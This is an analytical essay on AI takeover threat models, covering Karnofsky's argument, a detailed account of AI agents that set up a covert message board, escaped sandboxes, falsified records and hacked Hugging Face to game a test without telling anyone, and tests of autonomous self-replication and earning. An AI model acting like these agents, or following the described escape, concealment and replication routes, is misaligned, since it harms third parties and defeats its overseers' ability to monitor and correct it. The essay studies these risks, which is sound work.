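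Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit into a small space, possibly underground, but its electricity use would be difficult to hide. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the 480,000 chips behind the estimate of 7 million digital workers would draw about 340 megawatts before cooling. A front company could use that much power openly if it gave a false reason for it, and many companies now have a good reason to run a large data centre.

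AIs that rely on fakery do not need a new site, but the company still expects results from them. Suppose that 8 million copies could divert only 1% of their effort before anyone noticed a drop in output. That would be equivalent to 80,000 full-time conspirators, which is a large organization but far smaller than a rival civilization. The total population is therefore an upper limit on the number working towards a takeover, and the real number could be much smaller until the AIs act openly.

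In the last stage, the headquarters has enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. AIs elsewhere then begin to help it openly. People can shut down the ones they catch, but meanwhile they may get little use out of their own servers and robots. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that people in civil wars can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

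Karnofsky thinks the outcome depends on "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." The resources seem to matter much more than the number. In 1900, fewer than 200,000 Britons governed nearly 300 million people in India. They had better weapons and organization, and Indian soldiers and officials worked for them. This suggests that AIs might not need to outnumber people, and that greater numbers alone would not be enough.

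Karnofsky also compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is harmless because it has no body. Amodei adds that people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met. But the people on the other planet would have their own food and power stations, and nobody on Earth could switch them off. The AIs start out on human hardware and would need the headquarters to become that safe.

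### If there are only a few copies

Karnofsky thinks it would in many ways be more dangerous if people were cautious and ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's hardware. He borrows Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is the computing power that anyone could buy or rent, and a spark is a single AI that gets free. That AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, and earn money to rent more servers. From the outside, this might look like an ordinary group renting servers for a trading business.

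Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of how fast a misaligned AI could spread by renting chips. Seven million digital workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 per chip, so an AI that rented a thousand chips could run about 15,000 workers. The confidence interval extends from fewer than one worker per chip to about 600.

The two cases form a dilemma. If people create many AIs, the AIs will already be everywhere when they turn hostile. If people create few, the first to escape will have plenty of hardware available and hardly any competition for it.

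The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Chips that aren't running human-level AI may be in use for other work, and the escaped AI would have to outbid or rob whoever was using them. A world cautious enough to restrict human-level AI would probably also watch it closely, and with few copies there would be fewer chances for one to escape. Most importantly, governments could require data-centre companies to find out who was renting large amounts of computing power. The argument does show that limiting the number of AIs is not enough if the hardware remains freely available. The argument also depends on poor computer security, which Karnofsky believes is widespread.

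### Why no person has taken over the world

In the LessWrong post *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, Alex Altair also starts with a single AI. He asks why no human has ever taken over the world, then checks whether each reason would also stop a human-level AI that wanted to do so.

Some of the reasons a person doesn't take over the world would not apply to an AI. Most people don't want to rule the world and would find the effort exhausting, but an AI might not get exhausted. Any person can die in an accident, but an AI that has copied itself can survive the loss of a copy. Until it makes its first copy, it is easier to get rid of than a person, because someone only has to delete its files.

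Other reasons would apply to both. The AI might lack the skill or the starting resources. It might, as under Shulman's rule, prefer cooperating to a gamble it would probably lose. It would also face competition. People quickly seize any opportunity to gain an advantage, so an AI that started an online business should expect ordinary profits, especially if many similar AIs had already done the same. Competition would be weakest in Karnofsky's few-copies case, where there would be hardly any similar AIs.

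Like Sotala, Altair notes that the AI would depend on people until it could keep its own hardware running. He concludes that such an AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual person, depending on its circumstances. His conclusion is much more modest than Karnofsky's, mainly because he does not assume a huge population of AIs already working together.

A commenter on Altair's post imagines that a would-be world ruler faces a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it. One AI would almost certainly fail, the commenter says, but "maybe" one of a thousand would succeed. The chance of getting past every obstacle is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance that at least one AI succeeds is therefore about 4% with a thousand AIs and almost 99% with 100,000. This is the simplest argument that numbers matter even if the AIs do not cooperate. But it assumes that the attempts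 are independent. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and each failure would alert people to the next attempt.

The same commenter thinks an army or company of completely loyal copies could be very powerful, because its leaders would not have to worry about mutiny, theft or staff leaving for better pay. Human rulers spend a lot of effort on these problems. This advantage depends on the copies being loyal, which the commenter assumes.

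In *Human level AI can plausibly take over the world*, the LessWrong user anithite describes a quicker route from one AI to a dangerous one. The post responds to stories in which an AI rapidly makes itself smarter or becomes better than every expert at hacking or persuasion. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long critique of arguments about AI risk, likewise says that such "sci-fi" elements are a common reason people dismiss these arguments. According to anithite, an AI needs none of this, because it can do more harm just by using more computing power. In the post's example, a lonely person talks to an AI agent, which writes a program that lets it keep thinking outside the conversation and uses paid access to the model to build up money and abilities.

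This provides an everyday starting point that Karnofsky's essay lacks, without requiring a huge population of AIs or an escape from a laboratory. But an agent that pays for access to a model is still running on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the account. anithite also suggests asking a current language model to write about an evil AI that is bad at hacking, and says the story should eventually include the AI coercing people into acting for it. A model could pass that test by writing a plausible story even if the plan wouldn't work.

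Elsewhere anithite lists the skills that might be enough. The AI would need to do complete software projects and make plans about as well as a fairly bright person. It would also need to find security flaws about as well as Google's Project Zero, a team that specializes in finding them. Such an AI is human-level in the sense that some humans can do each of these things, though the last skill is rare.

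### Turning copies into useful work

A million new copies would not automatically do a million people's work. A company that hired a million people tomorrow would not know what work to give most of them. It would have to divide the work, put the tasks in the right order, and stop people from undoing each other's changes. Many results would also have to wait for clinical trials or factories, however quickly the AIs worked.

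Chan and colleagues list similar limits on research. Extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and some important projects are hard to divide. Experiments also need computing power, so a developer cannot use all its chips to run AI researchers. Large training runs can take three months or more, regardless of how many AI researchers are available.

Cost is another problem. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for a software task that takes a person an hour. But heavy use of agents can be expensive. OpenAI reports that the top tenth of its researchers by agent use each use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. AIs that had to pay for their own hardware could not afford that much use unless the work brought in a lot of money.

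There are good replies to these objections. AIs could manage other AIs, and if the numbers grew gradually, companies would have years to learn how to organize them. Anthropic can already keep 30,000 agents busy, though people set the direction. Some jobs also divide easily. Thousands of copies can look for security flaws in different programs at the same time, without needing a factory or a regulator's approval.

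The number of AIs needed also depends on the task. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. If human-level AIs could do the same work, tens of thousands of them might be enough to speed up AI research substantially. Occupying a country would take far more. Karnofsky's argument would therefore still hold with far fewer than 300 million AIs, but it would depend more on which tasks they were good at and less on there being nearly as many AIs as people.

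### Rival governments

Karnofsky's scenario includes little international politics. A government that expected a rival to reach human-level AI first might see this as a threat to its survival and block chip sales, steal the model or sabotage the project. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could prompt rivals to threaten or take preemptive action. The developer might never run several hundred million copies on research and trading, because its own government might take over the hardware for military work or a rival might destroy it.

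This makes any particular story about 2036 less likely, including Karnofsky's, but it does not clearly make people safer. Governments in a race would have less time to check whether their AI was misaligned, and whichever was behind would have the strongest reason to skimp on those checks. Competition could also stop any one country's AI from dominating, but that would help only if the AIs on different sides did not work together, and Karnofsky assumes they would.

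A race might even give the AIs their headquarters. Governments that feared attacks on their AI projects would have good reason to move the projects to fortified sites with their own power supplies, guarded by soldiers and closed to outside inspectors. The AIs would not have to buy or hide such a site, but they would still have to take control of it from the people who ran it.

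## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Karnofsky assumed in 2022 that AIs would work together, when there was hardly any evidence about whether they would. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as the first known unauthorized attack by a group of automated agents.

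*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Cotra also wrote the report from which Karnofsky took his computing figures.

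### An impossible test and a message board

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to break in through that flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to find out the most its models could do.

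About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

Some of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

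Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared a store of software packages, and agents could see traces of what others had fetched from it. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realized it could leave messages there in folder names, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

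Agents had done this before, during training in May, when some left each other notes in the same store. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the store, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were again using the store to communicate.

OpenAI thinks the internal model had learned in training to use improvised channels like this one. If so, deleting the messages didn't remove the model's tendency to use such channels.

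### How long the attack lasted and how it ended

The published accounts give different dates because some include the attackers' preparation and others count only their time inside Hugging Face's systems. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 13 July. Hugging Face also says the attackers were inside its systems for only about two and a half days. Part of the difference is that the actions on 9 July were mostly preparation, such as escaping from the sandbox, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

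These are the main events, with times in UTC from the investigators, OpenAI and Hugging Face:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working login credentials of Hugging Face users on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A specially prepared dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose internal credentials |
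| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face's record of the attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

The record ends about 58 hours after the first disclosure on 11 July, which matches the two and a half days.

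OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of one group joined the attack, but that group consisted of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours and were already cooperating in ways OpenAI had not allowed. The figure is weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to an invitation to attack a company, because most agents apparently never found the board.

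The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The investigators think some outside process killed the agents that stopped on 12 July, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is the company's own judgement in hindsight.

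The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the hacking tests, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

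### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

The first 285 or so transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity, so OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in it. They estimate that the final data cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board, so the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable.

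The findings about motives are less certain. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes, often sided with the agents it was reading about, and might have deliberately misled the investigators without their noticing.

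OpenAI also limited what they could study. It set the period, agreed the seven questions with them in advance and could remove confidential details from the report. They could not run the internal research model themselves, because OpenAI had locked it away. The period officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

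### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer. Some agents learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

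OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and received full marks. Hundreds of agents working together failed to discover this, and they broke into another company to solve a problem that the check would have caused.

They hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several motives:

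| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI judged that about 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI says only that the agents were trying to steal solutions. The difference may be small, because records of earlier attempts could have served both purposes. The investigators also did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

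Neither account suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Still, the agents collected passwords, administrator rights and other people's computers because these might help them pass a test. An AI with a much larger goal would also have reason to collect them, because they might help it reach that goal.

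### How they divided the work

The agent that started the board was running low on the computing budget OpenAI had given it. On 9 July, it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the board's most important early coordinator. It gave out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

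Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and participants specialized in different parts of the break-in. Agents also invented rules for sharing equipment. An agent could put a "hold" on a file so that others would leave it alone, or announce a plan and give others time to veto it. These rules often worked, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

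Sharing discoveries is a large advantage in hacking. Suppose an attack has five steps and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. An agent working alone has a 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, chance of completing all five. If 50 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes all five is about 1 in 2,000. But if all 50 try each step and share the first success, the chance of passing any one step is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, and the chance of passing all five is about 97%.

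This example assumes that the agents fail independently and that their failures don't alert the defenders, neither of which is quite true. But the attack on Hugging Face followed the same pattern. One agent found a way to make a server disclose its credentials, another repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds then built on it.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the others. For example, some tried to crash the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this failed, they could not finish their task. Others set up programs that would send back information about the scorer after they had finished, when they could no longer benefit from it. Several of these experiments ended the runs of the agents that tried them.

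The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many of the volunteers had little budget left. Others thought they had already spoiled their chances because the flag appeared in their records, and recruiters used this to pressure them. At least one agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, but only after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer decided not to risk its own task and deleted its reporting program minutes before it finished.

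Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe a single agent that refused completely. It noticed that another agent had uploaded harmful datasets, called this malicious and decided to stay away. Others set limits on what they would do. When one agent asked whether it could use a hacked computer to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

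Even the agent that refused did not tell anyone at OpenAI. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

### Why would AIs trust one another?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Karnofsky's essay by asking why the AIs would trust each other. Joining a conspiracy against humanity is risky because an AI has to reveal its intentions to others that might report it, and its allies might turn on it once people are out of the way.

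The agents at OpenAI trusted each other almost immediately. They discussed cheating on a board where anyone could post under any name, followed instructions from agents they knew nothing about, and shared valuable discoveries without asking for anything in return. The investigators saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. They also noticed that agents could understand very terse messages, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

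This is good evidence that copies of a model can cooperate without anyone telling them to. It answers only part of Kulveit's question, because the agents had little reason to betray each other. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them, and one agent's success did not reduce another's. AIs that seized power would have to decide who controlled the money, the weapons and the computers, and the agents in this incident had nothing comparable to divide. Human allies who cooperate well during a war often quarrel over the peace terms.

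OpenAI had also trained the internal model to work in teams. A developer could try to teach its models to cooperate only through approved channels, and OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more wary of messages from unverified sources. But companies want agents that work well together, so they are unlikely to stop training them to cooperate.

A group whose members trust each other easily is also easy to infiltrate. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which prove that two messages have the same author. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature. If OpenAI's staff had known about the board a few days earlier, they could probably have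 disrupted the attack by posting false instructions.

### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Even if copies of one model cooperate, the world will contain AIs from many companies and governments, and some people expect these to stop any one AI from taking over. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to stories in which one country or company uses AI to dominate the rest. But he says it doesn't help if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, because all the AIs would then be on the same side.

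This reply is correct if its assumption holds, but the objection denies that assumption. The July incident can't settle the disagreement because both models came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, but this doesn't show that agents from different companies would help each other.

Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, which is some evidence that AI can be used to stop AI. The investigators had a worse experience with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, it described how an agent had submitted harmful code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When they asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents had approved the action. An AI guard may be less reliable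 when it is a copy of the AI it is guarding against. A balance of power would depend on AIs being different enough to disagree, and on at least some of them being loyal to people.

We also learn little from the incident about goals that last for months or years. The agents shared a goal for a few days because OpenAI had set them the same kind of test. When a search of Hugging Face's systems turned up nothing useful, the early coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. Agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but they rarely considered how to keep people from noticing them. It would be much harder for AIs to behave well for years while waiting for a chance to act together, as they do in Karnofsky's scenario.

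Tools and access can nevertheless outlast the agents that obtained them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. The later group only had to find what the earlier one had left, so the two did not need to share a long-term plan.

### How good AI is at hacking

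Other AI agents broke into real systems in 2026. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in tests that the company had set up incorrectly. OpenAI's agents also took over a computing environment set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to reach the internet. These cases are known because the AI companies or their targets investigated and published them, so there may be others.

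Controlled tests give a better idea of how often AI succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in one test and 6 of 10 in a later one.

A small improvement in reliability at each step may be enough to double the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, 3 successes in 10 would correspond to a 96.3% chance of completing each step, and 6 in 10 to 98.4%. But with only ten attempts in each test, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. The results show that AI can carry out a long attack from start to finish, but there are too few of them to show how fast it is improving.

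Unlike a simulation, the attack shows how a real company with real defences responded. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling much larger parts of the company's infrastructure in under 13 hours. But OpenAI had given them a great deal of computing power and removed their safeguards. OpenAI says the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the models are any less able to carry out such an attack.

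### From one company to a whole society

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At that rate, the 7 million "digital workers" that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could run could attack 10,000 organizations at once. But this assumes that every target is about as vulnerable as Hugging Face, and that the agents could organize thousands of attacks as well as they organized one. Banks, power companies and armies use different systems, and some of their most important equipment is not connected to the internet.

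Breaking into a system is also easier than keeping it out of action. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and shut the agents out within days. After the attack on Ukraine's power grid that Sotala describes, engineers restored electricity within hours by operating the substations by hand. To disable a society, AIs would have to do damage faster than people could repair it, in many places at once, and keep doing so after everyone knew about the attack. They would also have to spare the power stations and networks they needed themselves.

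The best reason to think one breach could become thousands is that many organizations depend on the same software. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and reached thousands of computers because they shared the same weaknesses.

OpenAI's agents tried something that could have spread in a similar way. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into use. They also replaced a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's own package store, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine ran their version. If AIs altered software that hospitals, banks and electricity companies all install, they would not have to break into each one separately. But they would still have to turn that access into lasting damage before the software's makers noticed and removed the change.

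Hacking is therefore more convincing as a way to obtain money, information and computing power than as a way to defeat humanity by itself. The agents in July gained some of these things but still depended on OpenAI's machines. Most of the attack stopped when their runs on those machines ended on 12 July.

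## Copying itself and earning money outside its developer's control

AIs running on machines that their developer couldn't switch off would be much harder to stop than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR described this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air, Volkov and colleagues explain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that METR's threat model concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

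METR had proposed an earlier version of the idea in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines the ability involved, which it calls "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

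- earn an income, whether by honest work or by crime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into extra computing power
- set itself up on new machines and improve itself

A lasting population also needs a model that is already outside its developer's control, and enough copies must survive attempts to shut them down. Rogue replication therefore depends on several conditions all being met, which is the kind of scenario Sotala's critics objected to. Hijacking computers removes one of the conditions, because the AI then doesn't need money to rent them.

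### How a model gets out

The 2023 definition is meant to cover what an AI could do after someone leaks or steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, so it doesn't require the AI to escape. The developer of an open-weight model has already published this file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further to bring out dangerous skills.

Companies keep the weights of most of the strongest models on their own servers. To get free, such a model would have to copy a very large and closely guarded file to somewhere else. (A rogue deployment inside the company, the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, would not need to escape.)

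The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, within a year anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as today's best closed ones. The first AI to spread on its own may therefore be one that a person released on purpose. That would be human misuse as long as the AI did what the person wanted, and it would become a case of misaligned AI if the copies started pursuing their own aims.

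### Tests of copying

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests four groups of skills that replication requires: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The scoring was generous, since at least one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. An AI with a 7% chance of succeeding at each attempt would pass about half the time. This measure is fair if the AI can keep trying, but not if it would be caught after its first mistake.

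RepliBench also scored each skill separately. An AI with a 50% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

Success on the self-replication tests run by the UK's AISI rose from about 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. Those abilities would be among the most essential for a rogue AI population. The institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

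Air and colleagues, who work at the research group Palisade, went further in 2026 by testing the whole process at once. An agent started on one machine and had to find a security flaw in a web application on another, obtain login details, copy a model across with the software to run it, and get the copy to answer questions. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the agent refused to take part:

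| Agent | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
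| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, to copy. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a different AI on a hacked computer, not whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic. The two Qwen models in the table did copy themselves, and the smaller one needed only one data-centre chip.

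The models' copies could also make further copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

That run shows that a chain is possible, but most attempts failed. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be about 1 in 1,000. If a copy could retry, even a 6% success rate would give it a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts, provided that the failures didn't alert anyone.

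The tests made several things easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no further defences. The next target was always at a known address, and in the run across three continents every machine had the powerful chip that the model needed. On the real internet, an AI would have to search for such machines, and their owners would probably notice someone else using their expensive chips. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could keep its access, which the UK institute doubts.

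Anthropic published its own tests in October 2026, which looked at cheap devices instead. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) could do many of the individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete it on a simplified network with some security measures removed. Anthropic projected that the smaller models would reach this ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already copied itself in a third of its attempts, but its targets were easy, so the two results are compatible.

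Cheap devices are poorly suited to running an AI because they have little memory. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes in a common format, or about 15 if heavily compressed, and a typical smart television has only a few. Anthropic combined many devices so that together they could run a model. Running the model is much slower and harder than moving it. Sending 15 gigabytes over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes about 100 minutes, but Anthropic said that parts of the replication process could take days on weak hardware. Its experiments did not show an AI spreading through commercial data centres.

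Keeping a population of copies running for months is harder than making one copy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR, says autonomous replication would probably require an AI that can complete tasks lasting weeks. At the time, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR's estimate of that length for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, or two working days. Palisade's chain took less than three hours, which suggests that the weeks-long requirement has more to do with what comes after copying, such as earning money, dealing with suppliers and recovering from shutdowns.

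While the test results were improving, AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally included it among the thresholds that would require stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds entirely in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so the ability no longer affects whether the company releases a model. The companies may still consider replication dangerous and expect other rules to cover the same models. But giving it less weight is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning only months later that small models could soon spread across the internet.

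### Simulated profit, honest income and theft

The evidence that AI can earn money is weaker than the evidence that it can copy itself, partly because "an AI made money" can mean several things. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business. A profit there shows that the AI can set prices and track stock over a long period. But the simulated customers can't reverse a payment through their bank, and suppliers don't ask the AI to prove its identity. Anthropic's Project Vend was more realistic, because Claude ran a small real shop in the company's office. Even so, people provided the premises and restocked the shelves, and they knew that an AI was in charge. A rogue AI would have to hide that it was an AI or find customers who didn't care.

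The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how well an AI could earn money through honest work. The best score in July 2026 was 16.1%, so an AI at that level would have to attempt about six projects for each one that a client accepted. The projects take a professional about 25 hours on average. If the AI's computing cost $1 to $10 for each of those hours, as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5 on software tasks, one attempt would cost $25 to $250. The AI would need to earn $155 to $1,550 from each accepted project just to cover its computing.

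Some freelance projects pay that much, so honest work could be profitable. But the calculation applies one model's costs to another model's success rate, and it assumes that work keeps coming, even though a freelancer who fails five clients out of six will soon have bad reviews. The index also supplies the projects, whereas a rogue AI would have to win them, often on websites that ask for identity documents and a bank account. It might pay a person to open accounts in their name. It could also avoid the jobs it does badly, which would raise its success rate well above 16%.

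An AI that stole money would not have to keep clients happy, but its victims would want to find it. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that hackers already use AI agents to extort companies and to find unknown security flaws, and that researchers at Google and Anthropic had described groups using swarms of agents to automate attacks. People direct these operations and keep the proceeds. So there is good evidence that AI can help criminals make money, but much less evidence that an AI could run a criminal business by itself, launder the money and spend it on servers.

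A rogue AI might be able to keep running even if it could only copy itself or only earn money. If it were good at breaking into computers, for example, it could steal computing power without earning anything.

### When a rogue population grows

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how much each copy earns, how much its server costs, and how quickly people shut copies down. Suppose that each copy earns R dollars a month and pays C for its server. It spends the rest on starting new copies, which cost K each to set up. K covers things like deposits, false identities and failed attempts. Each month people shut down a share d of the copies and seize what they have earned. The population then changes each month by a factor of

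(1 − d) × (1 + (R − C)/K).

It grows if this is above 1, which means that d must be below

(R − C) / (R − C + K).

The following numbers are invented. A server costs $1,000 a month, setting up a new copy costs $2,500, and the population starts at 1,000 copies.

| Revenue per copy per month | Copies shut down each month | Monthly growth factor | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 5% | 1.14 | About 4,800 |
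| $1,500 | 10% | 1.08 | About 2,500 |
| $1,500 | 16.7% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
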